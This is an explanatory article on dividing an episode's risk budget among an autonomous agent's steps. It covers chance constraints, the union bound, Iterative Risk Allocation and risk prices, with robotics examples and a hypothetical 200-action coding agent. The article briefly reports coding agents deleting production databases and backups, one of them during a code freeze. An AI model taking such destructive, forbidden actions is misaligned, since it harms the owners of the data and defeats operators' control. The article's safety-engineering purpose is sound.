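# Dividing an episode's risk budget among the steps of an agent's plan

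## What is an episode-level risk budget, and why is a limit on each step not enough?

An episode-level risk budget is a cap on the probability that an autonomous system does something unacceptable at any point during a task. The designer sets the cap before the task begins, and every risky action uses up part of it. The idea comes from robotics, where planners have divided such budgets among the time steps of a planned route since 2008. Researchers have recently begun to try it on language-model agents, which sometimes read files, run commands and call outside services hundreds of times in one task.

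An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on a task. A *step* is one action within it, such as a tool call, a shell command or the turn of a rudder. A *violation* is an event that the designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision or the loss of production data. The *episode budget*, written δ, is the highest probability of at least one violation that the designer permits over the whole episode. With a δ of 1%, on average no more than ten runs in a thousand should contain a violation, and a run with several violations counts only once.

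The more familiar way to keep an agent safe is to limit the risk of each step. A monitor estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. This is easy to build and may be enough for a short task, but it doesn't limit the total risk over the episode.

### How small risks compound

Suppose that every step has the same probability p of causing a violation, and that the steps are independent. One step passes safely with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

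$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

Two hundred steps with a 0.1% risk each give an episode risk of about 18%. At 1% each, they give about 87%. A per-step limit permits these totals, though the actual risk will usually be lower because most actions fall well below the limit. The limit doesn't cap the episode's total risk. At 0.1% per step, an agent that takes 400 steps instead of 200 raises its episode risk from 18% to 33% without ever breaking the limit. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, make the same criticism of guardrails that check language-model agents one step at a time, and propose a budget that the whole workflow shares.

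The formula needs some care because real agents do not fail independently from step to step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the matching formula for success, the chance of getting one step right raised to the number of steps, as only a baseline, because agents recover from some errors and because errors depend on one another. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 linked subtasks and found pass rates 33 percentage points above the product of the pass rates on the separate subtasks. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, since the median successful run on the longest chains took 14 calls, too few to work through all 20 subtasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explored a constant rate of failure, under which an agent with a 50% chance of success on one day's work has a 25% chance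 on two days' work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since dropped the hypothesis.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents in 180 scenarios against an adaptive attacker, first with at most four turns and then with at most ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, much less than the increase to about 76% expected under the formula with a constant, independent risk per turn. Some runs ended before they reached the limit, which would make the increase smaller. Some scenarios are also presumably harder than others, so an agent still safe after four turns is probably in an easier one.

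The formula is therefore only an illustration. That is little reason for comfort, because most of this evidence concerns task success, where an agent that botches an edit can notice and fix it. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a database cannot undo the deletion. Dependence between steps can also change the total risk only within a range. If each of n steps carries risk p, the episode risk is at least p, when the violations all happen together or not at all, and at most np, when no two of them can happen in the same run. For 200 steps at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 20%. A designer who does not know how an agent's errors depend on one another has to plan for 20%.

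### Limiting the whole run

Engineers call a limit on the probability of breaking some rule a chance constraint. Write Vᵢ for the event that step i causes a violation. A step-wise constraint caps each Pr(Vᵢ) separately. A *joint chance constraint* caps the probability that at least one of them happens:

$$\Pr(V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_n) \le \delta .$$

The system's owner generally cares about the joint version. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of an autonomous underwater vehicle that maps the seabed unsupervised for up to 20 hours. Traveling closer to the bottom improves the map but makes a crash more likely. The operator wants to limit the chance of losing the vehicle over the whole mission, rather than at any particular moment.

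The planner in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) lets the user set a limit on the probability of violating constraints. For example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft might accept a 0.001% chance of straying into a storm or a no-fly zone during the flight. The alternative is to assign a value to the vehicle and let the planner maximise expected reward. Ono and Williams object that any such value is arbitrary, since it is hard to weigh a scientific discovery against a lost vehicle. The 2014 paper adds that a large penalty for violations does not guarantee any bound on their probability.

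Operators of real vehicles have worked this way, with much higher risk limits. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, describe a 2009 expedition that sent a robot submarine under an Antarctic glacier. The director of the centre that owned the vehicle set an acceptable probability of losing it for each of four candidate sets of missions, from 10% for the smallest set to 23% for the largest. The first estimates were far too high, ranging for the smallest set from 26% with optimistic experts to 56% with pessimistic ones. The team brought the estimates within the director's limits by redesigning a faulty actuator and planning to monitor the vehicle over the first few dozen kilometres of each mission, where they could still recover it. After the vehicle later struck the ice, the team estimated the risk of losing it at about 5% for each of two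 further missions and 9% for the two together. The director approved them, and the vehicle returned from both.

The director's limits applied to sets of missions. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) distinguishes a mission, which is a single run of the vehicle, from a campaign, which is a set of missions. This distinction is easy to miss with software agents because they cost little to restart. Over a series of episodes, a budget of 1% per episode is a per-step limit, with each episode as a step. An operator who runs 100 independent episodes, each using its full 1%, has a 63% chance of at least one violation. Whoever chooses δ therefore needs to know roughly how many episodes there will be.

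### From one budget to many allowances

The joint constraint is what the owner wants, but it is hard to check. For a vehicle, as Ono and colleagues explain, it calls for an integral over many uncertain quantities at once, with no closed-form answer. For a coding agent nobody can even write the integral down. The *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality, gets round the difficulty. Let 1[A] equal 1 if the event A happens and 0 if it does not. Then

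$$\mathbf{1}[V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[V_1] + \dots + \mathbf{1}[V_n],$$

$$\Pr(V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n) \;\le\; \Pr(V_1) + \dots + \Pr(V_n).$$

The first line holds because, if anything goes wrong, at least one term on the right equals 1. The second line follows from averaging both sides, since the average of 1[A] is the probability of A. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so the bound holds however the steps depend on each other.

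That turns one hard constraint into n easier ones. If the risk of each step i stays below an allowance δᵢ, and the allowances sum to no more than δ, then the joint constraint holds. Choosing the allowances is called risk allocation, and control engineers still use it. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces its joint constraints this way.

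The simplest choice is an equal split, δᵢ = δ/n, so a 1% budget over 200 steps leaves 0.005% for each step. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes this as simple but generally conservative, meaning that it forbids more than necessary. The equal split serves mostly as a baseline and as the starting point that Ono and Williams improve on.

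Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, write the same condition in terms of safety. If the whole mission must stay safe with probability S, and each of its N steps must meet the same standard s, then the union bound requires

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

As N grows, the first term approaches 1 and the second vanishes, so the required safety of each step approaches certainty whatever S is. For S = 99%, or a budget of 1%:

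| Steps in the episode | Episode risk if each step carries 0.1% (independent) | Equal allowance under a 1% budget | Required safety of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Wang and Gros regard this as a serious defect. On a long mission, the step limits come so close to requiring certainty that they work like flat prohibitions, and the method ignores correlations between violations at different moments. They prefer to handle the probability for the whole mission directly, though they concede that this is harder because it involves probabilities over entire trajectories.

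Ono and colleagues are less concerned about the waste, and they calculate how large it can be. If no two violations can happen in the same run, the step risks add up to exactly the episode risk and nothing is wasted. If the violations are independent, a 1% budget that every step uses in full produces an episode risk of a little over 0.99%, so the waste is negligible. The waste is greatest when a single violation always brings all the others with it. Then 200 steps with a risk of 0.005% each produce an episode risk of only 0.005%, and 199 parts in 200 of the budget go unused. Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the first case than to the last, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle has not usually hit another.

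That judgement seems fair for obstacles, but it is less obviously right for a software agent, which may hold one mistaken belief (such as which server is live) and act on it twenty times. Still, the waste only makes the agent more cautious than necessary, provided that each allowance covers the risk of its step.

The union bound adds little to the strictness of an equal split, though people tend to blame it. With a 1% budget over 200 steps, the union bound allows each step a risk of 0.005%. If the steps were known to be independent, the largest equal allowance would be 0.005025%. Almost all of the strictness comes from the length of the episode. The designer can still divide the budget unequally among the steps.

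### A coding agent with 200 actions

Suppose a coding agent needs 200 actions to repair a live service. In 180 of these, it reads files and logs or runs trials in a sandbox, a copy isolated from the real service. Another 17 are changes it can reverse, such as an edit to a configuration file under version control. The other three could do serious harm: a migration that restructures the production database, a deployment of new code to production, and the deletion of old backups. A violation is lasting damage to the service or its data. The episode budget is 1%.

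Agents have already taken such grave actions. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that should have prevented any change to production. In April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with all the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites the company's founder as saying that one call to the cloud provider caused all the damage.

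A per-step limit of 1% fails in this example even on generous assumptions. Suppose the 197 lesser actions carry no risk and each of the three grave actions carries exactly 1%. The monitor approves every action, but if the three risks are independent, the episode risk is almost 3%, about three times the budget.

An equal split keeps the total within 1%, but it gives nine tenths of that budget to actions that can hardly hurt anyone. The 180 reads and trials receive a total of 0.9%, the 17 reversible changes 0.085%, and the three grave actions 0.015%. If the database migration carries a true risk of 0.2%, the agent is not allowed to run it, although that risk is only a fifth of the whole budget and the repair may be impossible without the migration.

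So someone has to decide which of the 200 actions deserve the risk. The agent will probably also have to depart from its list. If a migration fails halfway, for example, the agent has to roll it back and try again, which nobody allowed for at the start, so it needs a record of how much of the 1% is left. This all assumes that someone can tell whether deleting those old backups carries a risk of 0.2% or 0.002%.

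## How does a planner divide the budget over a plan that is fixed in advance?

Ono and Williams explain risk allocation with a racing car. The driver wants to finish as quickly as possible, with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall anywhere on the course. The car never follows the planned line exactly, so a good driver plans a line that leaves a safety margin between the car and the walls. A narrower margin allows a shorter path but makes a crash more likely.

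The driver can finish sooner by staying well clear of the wall on the straight and cutting close at the corner than by keeping the same margin all the way round. Driving closer to the wall shortens the path on the inside of a corner but saves no time on the straight. The chance of a crash over the whole race is still at most 0.1%.

The planner sets the allowances before the race, using what it knows about the course and the car. Revising them during the race is a separate problem.

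### From allowance to safety margin

Where risk is worth taking depends on the route, but the planner can't choose a route without knowing how close to the walls it may go at each step. Ono and Williams therefore split the work into two stages. The upper stage sets the allowances δ₁, …, δ_T for the T steps, which must sum to no more than the budget δ. The lower stage finds the best route with those allowances held fixed.

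The lower stage first turns each allowance into a safety margin. Suppose that the vehicle's position at step i has a Gaussian (bell-curve) error, with standard deviation σᵢ in the direction of the wall. The margin is then

$$m_i \;=\; \sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_i) \;=\; \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-2\delta_i),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, the form that Ono and Williams use. An allowance of 1% gives a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, because a Gaussian error exceeds that distance in a given direction 1% of the time.

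The planner then moves each wall inwards by its margin and looks for the best route through the remaining space, as if the vehicle would follow it perfectly. The margins now account for all the randomness, so this is an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve. Ayton and Levine (2016) note in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, an introduction for an MIT robotics course, that any optimal solver will work in principle.

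The σᵢ come from a model of the vehicle. In the linear model that Ono and Williams use, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t .$$

Here A describes how the vehicle moves by itself, B describes how it responds to the control u_t, and w_t is a random disturbance with covariance Σ_w. Each disturbance carries over into later steps, so after t steps the state has covariance

$$\Sigma_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^k\, \Sigma_w\, (A^k)^{\mathsf T} .$$

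This formula does not include the controls, so the planner can compute every σᵢ before choosing a route. Errors usually accumulate, so a later step usually needs a wider margin than an earlier one with the same allowance.

Under the Gaussian formula, a step's margin grows slowly as its allowance shrinks. A step that received an entire 1% budget would need a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. With an equal share among 200 steps, or 0.005%, it would need 3.89, which is only about two-thirds wider for an allowance 200 times smaller. This may be one reason engineers still often settle for an equal split. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) fixes equal allowances as "the standard approximation" and mentions optimising them in two stages only as a possibility.

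### Iterative Risk Allocation

The upper stage still needs a way to pick the allowances. Ono and Williams use a loop that they call Iterative Risk Allocation:

1. Give every step the same allowance, δ/T.
2. Run the lower stage to get the best route under the current allowances.
3. At each step, compute the risk rᵢ that this route actually runs. If the route touches the safety margin, rᵢ equals δᵢ and the step is *active*. If the route stays further from the wall, rᵢ is smaller than δᵢ and the step is *inactive*.
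4. Reclaim part of the unused risk from each inactive step by setting its allowance to αδᵢ + (1 − α)rᵢ, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. Add up the risk that no step now holds and share it equally among the active steps.
6. Go back to the second line, and stop when a round no longer improves the plan by more than a chosen threshold.

Ayton and Levine add a tolerance for deciding whether a step counts as active. They also stop the loop if every step is active, since there is no unused risk to move, or if no step is active, since none could use the unused risk.

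The loop reclaims only part of the slack in each round. If it reclaimed all of it, the margin at an inactive step would widen until it met the current route, and the next route could not go any closer to the wall there. Ono and Williams report that a larger α, which leaves more of the slack in place, made the loop converge sooner, but to a worse plan.

Here is one round with made-up numbers. A car's plan has three steps, one on a straight, one at a corner and one on another straight. The budget is 3%, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m at every step, and α is 0.3. Splitting the budget equally at the start gives each step 1%, which requires a margin of 1.16 m. Suppose the fastest line that keeps those margins is exactly 1.16 m from the wall at the corner, but 1.50 m from it on the first straight and 1.25 m on the second.

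| Step | Starting allowance | Planned distance from wall | Actual risk | Allowance after reclaiming | Allowance after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First straight | 1.000% | 1.50 m | 0.135% | 0.394% | 0.394% |
| Corner | 1.000% | 1.16 m | 1.000% | 1.000% | 1.871% |
| Second straight | 1.000% | 1.25 m | 0.621% | 0.735% | 0.735% |
| Total | 3.000% | | 1.756% | 2.129% | 3.000% |

The planner takes a total of 0.871% from the two straights and gives it all to the corner, the only active step. The margin there shrinks from 1.16 m to 1.04 m, so the next line can pass 12 cm closer to the wall. If the line on the straights stays where it was, a second round raises the corner's allowance to 2.13% and reduces its margin to 1.01 m. Further rounds bring the allowance toward 2.24% and the margin toward 1.00 m, so the first round achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in margin.

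### What the loop guarantees

Ono and Williams prove that the plan never gets worse from one round to the next. When the loop reclaims risk from the inactive steps, it leaves each one an allowance above the risk that the current route runs there, so that route is still allowed. The tighter margins rule out some other routes, but none better than the current one. When the loop then gives the reclaimed risk to the active steps, their margins shrink, which only adds possible routes. A designer can therefore start the loop from another method's allowances and be sure of a plan at least as good.

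They do not prove that the loop finds the best plan, and it fails in some easily constructed cases. Suppose that a car touches its margin at two corners, and that each centimetre cut from the margin saves ten times as much time at the second corner as at the first. Both steps are active from the beginning, so there is no unused risk and the loop stops at the equal split. The driver would do better to move risk from the first corner to the second. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, cite a proof that the plan is optimal once all steps are active, but this example shows that that result can't hold in general. To find the best division, a planner has to compare how much a little more risk would improve the plan at each step, and the risk price is used for this comparison.

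The loop can also fail to find a shortcut. Suppose the fastest route runs through a gap between two rocks and needs an allowance of 2% at that step, but an equal split gives the step only 1%. The first plan goes around the rocks and stays well clear of them. The loop then marks the step as inactive and takes away some of its allowance, leaving it even further below the 2% that the shortcut needs.

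The loop can't begin if no route satisfies the equal split. This happens to the coding agent described earlier if its repair requires the database migration, which an equal split forbids. To use the loop here, a designer would have to start from an unequal split, and so would already need a rough idea of which actions should get more of the risk budget.

### The test on an underwater vehicle

Ono and Williams tested the method in simulation by having it keep an underwater vehicle close to the seabed. They used real depth data from Monterey Bay and a model of a real vehicle from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute. The vehicle travels at a constant 3 knots, and the planner controls only its depth, over 20 steps of five seconds each. Tides and currents disturb the depth at random. The planner must minimize the average planned altitude while allowing at most a 5% chance of touching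 the bottom during the 100 seconds.

Ono and Williams compared three methods by measuring how often each method's plan failed over 100,000 simulated runs. The older ellipsoidal method also replaces the joint constraint with separate limits for each step, but it uses a much cruder bound and in effect spreads the risk evenly. Particle control draws a set of random disturbances, here 20, and looks for a plan that crashes under no more than the permitted share of them, without dividing the budget among the steps.

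| Method | Realised failure (limit 5%) | Average planned altitude | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal method | below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481 s |

The ellipsoidal plan is so conservative that it uses almost none of the risk budget, and the vehicle flies almost twice as high as it needs to. Particle control produces the lowest flight but exceeds the risk limit, because 20 samples are too few to measure a 5% risk. Computing its plan also takes nearly five times as long as flying it. Ono and Williams conclude that the best altitude within the risk limit is between 51.1 and 55.2 m, so the altitude from risk allocation is within 10% of the best.

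This is a good result for risk allocation as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for the value of an unequal split, because the comparison leaves out the obvious baseline, an equal split under the union bound. The drop from 99.3 to 55.2 m therefore combines the gain from a better bound with the gain from a better division. A plot of the loop's progress, apparently from a different run, gives a rough idea of the size of the second gain. All its values lie between 82 and 88, so the loop improved on the equal split it started from by at most about 7%.

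The plan also left about a quarter of its budget unused. The measured failure rate was 3.7%, but it would have been about 4.9% if the route had used its allowances in full and violations at different steps were independent. Part of the gap may come from steps that were still inactive when the loop stopped. The rest probably comes from overlap, because a vehicle that has drifted too deep at one step is likely to be too deep five seconds later, and the union bound counts both violations against the budget.

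### Later versions

*Iterative Risk Allocation*, a December 2008 conference paper by Ono and Williams, extended the method to vehicles whose own position is uncertain. In the later journal paper, Ono and colleagues removed the loop for the simplest case. If the permitted region has no obstacles, the timetable is fixed and the budget is at most 50%, choosing the route and the allowances together is a *convex* problem, which means that any plan that cannot be improved by a small change is the best plan overall. Standard software can then find the optimum in a single run, and it would get the two-corner example right. The result is optimal only under the union bound, so it may still waste some of the budget.

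The convexity comes from the margin formula, in which each equal increase in a step's risk allowance shrinks the margin by less than the previous increase did.

Obstacles make the problem non-convex. A vehicle can pass a rock on the left or on the right, and the average of two good routes may go straight through the rock. Ono and colleagues search over these choices. They fix a side for each obstacle, solve the convex problem that remains, and discard any set of choices that provably can't beat the best plan so far. To make that check fast, they first solve a simpler version of each problem with the risks held fixed. The search would also find the gap between the two rocks that the simple loop missed.

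The same paper points out that a planner doesn't need to split the budget between alternatives. If the racing car can choose between two routes to the finish, the planner can work out margins for each with the full 0.1%, because the car will drive only one of them. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* applies similar reasoning to the sides of an obstacle. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a vehicle only has to stay beyond one of its four sides. An equal split can therefore give each obstacle one allowance at each step instead of four, which makes each allowance four times as large without any optimisation.

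Pilipovsky and Tsiotras applied Iterative Risk Allocation to *covariance steering*, in which the planner chooses both the average path and how widely the possible paths spread around it. The planner controls the spread through feedback, correcting the vehicle in proportion to how far it has strayed. In their example, a 300-kilogram spacecraft docks with another in orbit. The plan has 15 steps of four seconds and a risk budget of 3%, and the spacecraft must stay within the other craft's line of sight. The plan's true risk was 1.23% when the budget was split equally and 2.998% under Iterative Risk Allocation.

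Pilipovsky and Tsiotras count this as a success because the risk is now close to the design value, but using less than the whole budget is a fault only if the mission suffers. Here the extra risk produced only what they call a slight decrease in cost, which combines the thrust used with the distance from the target. An operator might prefer the equal split, which carries less than half the risk and performs almost as well.

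The 2.998% figure is also suspiciously high. Independent violations spread over many steps would give about 2.96%, and overlapping ones would give less. The figure may be the sum of the step risks rather than the chance of at least one violation.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* adds a penalty for each unit of allocated risk to the control cost, so that the planner doesn't use up the budget merely because it is available. In its example, a vehicle must get past an obstacle while keeping its total risk over ten steps within 15%. When the penalty is ten times higher, the vehicle takes a longer route and stays further from the obstacle.

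That work also addresses a difficulty in combining allowances with feedback. Stronger feedback reduces σᵢ, and a larger allowance reduces Φ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ). The margin is the product of the two, so the problem is no longer convex when the planner can vary both. Planners usually alternate, improving the allowances with the feedback fixed and then the feedback with the allowances fixed. The 2026 paper argues that this need not converge even to a local optimum. This is compatible with Ono and Williams's proof because a plan can stop getting worse without being the best one nearby, as the two-corner example shows.

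Its own solution is to compute 125 feedback rules in advance and have the solver choose one rule and the allowances together. With an obstacle in the way, the fastest version took 0.35 seconds on average, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule in turn. That is fast enough to repeat the calculation while the vehicle is moving, though the paper doesn't guarantee that a plan will still exist when the calculation is repeated.

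### Known dynamics and known noise

All of these methods require a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls and how large the random disturbances are. Ono and colleagues assume a linear model and Gaussian noise with a known covariance that does not depend on what the vehicle does. They argue that this independence is reasonable in their applications because, for example, turbulence is much the same wherever the aircraft goes.

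Ono and colleagues also set aside part of the budget for one case in which the model fails. A very large error may need a larger correction than the rudder or the engine can deliver, and the errors then stop being Gaussian. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vehicle respects its constraints and the controls also stay within their range, so the formula remains valid. This works because the model predicts how often the controls will reach their limits, so it would not help with an error that the model leaves out.

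In practice, engineers have to estimate the noise from data. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a planner knows the spread of an obstacle's position but estimates its average position from samples, then applies the margin formula as if the estimate were exact. Half the time, the estimate will put the obstacle further away than it really is, and the plan will exceed its risk limit. More samples make the excess smaller but do not change how often this happens.

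The remedy is to widen the margin according to the number of samples. In a simulation with a 5% budget and 1,259 samples, plans with the wider margin failed in about 1% to 2% of runs, while plans based on the true distribution failed in about 4.8%. The correction kept the plans within the limit, but more than half the budget went unused because the planner didn't know the true distribution and had to allow for errors in its estimate.

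That correction still assumes that the noise is Gaussian, and the low price of small allowances depends heavily on this. If a planner knows only the mean and the standard deviation, it can fall back on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution and gives a margin of

$$m_i = \sigma_i \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta_i}{\delta_i}} .$$

For an allowance of 1%, this margin is 9.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian distribution. For 0.005%, the equal share among 200 steps, it is 141 instead of 3.89. Few vehicles could find a route with margins that large. An equal split over a long episode is therefore tolerable only if there is good reason to believe that very large errors are as rare as in a Gaussian distribution.

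*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) replaces the separate allowances with a single region, called a tube, that covers the errors of the whole trajectory. It then calibrates one probability that the trajectory stays inside the tube. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution and avoids counting overlapping risks more than once.

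A coding agent lacks the inputs for the margin formula. A vehicle's planner can convert a risk allowance into a distance, and can always make a step safer by moving a little further from the wall. The coding agent could make its database migration safer by taking a fresh backup first or by rehearsing the migration on a copy. Each presumably lowers the risk, but the agent has no σ from which to calculate by how much.

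## How much risk should each action get when the stakes are very unequal?

If the coding agent knew how much each precaution lowers the risk of each action, it could compare how much it would gain by taking a little more risk at each step. This comparison leads to a simple rule for dividing the budget. How well the rule works depends on what the budget measures, and it can work quite badly when the budget measures only the probability of a violation.

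### The risk price

Let vᵢ(δᵢ) be the value the plan gets from step i when that step's allowance is δᵢ. This value could be time saved at a corner or hours of checking avoided. The planner chooses allowances that maximize the total value and sum to the episode budget δ.

Now move a small amount of risk ε from step i to step j. The total value changes by about

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[v_j'(\delta_j) - v_i'(\delta_i)\bigr],$$

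where the prime denotes the rate at which value rises with risk. If the bracket is positive, the move improves the plan. If it is negative, the opposite move does. So at the best division the bracket is zero for every pair of steps that hold any risk:

$$v_i'(\delta_i) = \lambda .$$

The common value λ, called the *risk price*, is also how much the whole plan would gain from one more unit of budget. A step gets no risk if even its first unit would be worth less than λ.

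This solves the two-corner example on which Iterative Risk Allocation failed. Suppose the corners share a 2% risk budget and the position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Under the Gaussian margin formula, a little extra risk brings the same benefit at either corner when the first has about 0.14% and the second about 1.86%. Compared with an even split, the margin is 33 cm wider at the first corner and 12 cm narrower at the second. Each centimetre matters ten times as much at the second corner, so the driver gains almost four times what he loses.

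Equalizing the marginal value of risk across steps guarantees the best division only if each extra unit of risk is worth less than the one before. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), which concerns companies that put revenue at risk to test new prices, calls this rule "the textbook benchmark" but doesn't recommend it, because the costs in its problem don't have the required shape.

### Finding the price of a Mars landing

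The price depends on the plan, and the plan depends on the price. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, get round this by guessing a price and correcting the guess. Dynamic programming is a standard method that works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every possible state. It can't handle a joint chance constraint directly, but it can handle a cost, so they add λ to the cost of every violation and minimise

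$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}] .$$

The planner solves this for a trial value of λ and computes the risk of the resulting plan. It then raises λ if the risk is above the budget and lowers it if the risk is below. Raising λ never raises the risk, so a root-finding algorithm can converge on the right value, usually in 10 to 30 rounds. By the union bound, a plan whose computed risk is within the budget also satisfies the joint constraint.

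The method still penalizes failure, although NASA Tech Briefs (2013) presents it as the alternative to "an arbitrary penalty on failure states". The operator chooses the risk limit, and the planner works out the penalty.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues tested it on a simulated Mars landing, using real terrain. The lander can correct its aim three times on the way down, by up to 3,000 m, then 20 m, then 6 m, and each correction has a random error. Landing on rocks or a steep slope counts as a violation. The objective is to minimize the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a given number of scientific targets.

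| Risk limit | Risk price | Risk of the plan | Expected drive | Lands near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.8 m | target D |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m | target E |
| 0.01% | 910 m | 0.009% | 645.5 m | target E |

With a 1% risk limit, the planner acts as if losing the rover were as bad as driving an extra 725 m, which no mission manager believes. This implied penalty is in metres because the planner's objective is measured in metres. Tightening the limit to 0.1% adds 7 m to the drive and removes almost a full percentage point of risk, which looks like an excellent trade. The low penalty shows that the 1% limit was far too loose for this site. A designer who sets the risk limit δ for a software agent ought to check the implied penalty for failure before settling on a round number.

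Real missions have used even looser limits. Ono, Pavone and colleagues report that when the rovers Spirit and Opportunity approached Mars, ground operators decided whether to correct the trajectory by checking the probability of a safe landing against thresholds of 91% and 96%.

### When no price fits the budget

With a risk limit of 0.1%, the plan uses less than a sixth of its budget. As the penalty on risk rises past about 800, the best landing site changes from D to E and the risk drops suddenly. No penalty gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, so the planner chooses the safer plan, which lands at E.

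The same thing can happen to a coding agent. Suppose it can run a migration in three ways, worth 0, 4 and 10, with risks of 0, 0.5% and 1%. Under a risk budget of 0.6%, the middle option is the best one allowed. But it beats the safest option only if the penalty per percentage point of risk is below 8, and it beats the riskiest only if the penalty is above 12, so no penalty selects it. A search for the right penalty would end at the option worth 0. Ayton and Williams (2018) use a similar example in *Vulcan* to argue against handling risk by penalties at all.

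*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal policy is a random choice, made once at the start, between two ordinary policies. For the Mars lander, this would mean aiming for D about one time in twelve and for E otherwise, which brings the overall risk up to 0.1% and saves about 60 cm of driving on average. Ayton and Williams prefer policies without randomness because they are easier to interpret and repeat. A random choice would also be hard to justify if the rover were lost.

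Schmid and colleagues also avoid the union bound. Their planner tracks whether a violation has already happened, so it counts only the first violation in a run. They warn that the resulting policies can be "controversial". When every safe action would greatly reduce task performance, the optimal policy may choose an action that is likely to cause a violation. A policy with a 1% budget could act safely in 99 situations out of 100 and ignore safety in the one where acting safely would reduce performance most.

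The union bound itself overestimates risk only slightly here. In a separate path-planning test, Ono, Pavone and colleagues summed the risk over steps and compared the total with the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs. The total was 8.70% and the failure rate 8.05% under a 10% limit, 0.95% and 0.81% under a 1% limit, and 0.09% and 0.06% under a 0.1% limit. The last failure rate is based on about six failures.

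### A market for risk

A price on risk also makes it easy to share one budget among several agents, since each needs to know only the price. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2009), Ono and Williams describe two unmanned aircraft at a forest fire, one dropping water and the other watching the fire. Both do better by flying low, but the water tanker gains more, so it should get more of the shared 0.1% risk of losing an aircraft.

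A central program announces a price p. Each agent i then chooses the risk Δᵢ that minimises its own cost plus what it pays for risk:

$$\min_{\Delta_i}\; J_i(\Delta_i) + p\,\Delta_i .$$

If the agents together request more risk than the budget allows, the program raises the penalty per unit of risk, and if they request less, it lowers the penalty. It repeats this until the total requested equals the budget. Although each agent considers only its own objective, Ono (2012) proves in *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk* that the resulting division is the same one a central planner would find.

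The market is also faster than a central planner. With two agents, the market took 6.4 seconds on average and the central planner 13.9. With eight, they took 37.5 and 318.5 seconds, not counting communication. Much of the market's speed comes from how the program adjusts the price. Raising the price in proportion to excess demand, as economists usually describe it, took 797.8 seconds with eight agents, so Ono and Williams use the same root-finding method as the Mars planner.

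The proof assumes that costs are convex, as described earlier, and that the agents affect each other only through the shared budget. Two coding agents editing the same service would soon break the second assumption. The idea has also come up in computer security, where Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2008) proposed using markets to decide how much risk an organisation should take in giving people access to information, and where.

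### The coding agent under a probability budget

To illustrate the rule, we can use it to divide the coding agent's 1% risk budget, with invented figures for harm. We treat the 180 reads and sandbox trials as harmless, so the budget is split among the 17 reversible changes and the three grave actions.

Suppose that getting the risk of action i down to δᵢ costs

$$k_i \ln(1/\delta_i)$$

units of checking. With this formula, each halving of the risk costs the same amount, which is plausible if every round of checking catches the same share of the remaining problems. Let k be 1 for a change and 5 for a grave action, because rehearsing a migration takes longer than rereading a configuration file.

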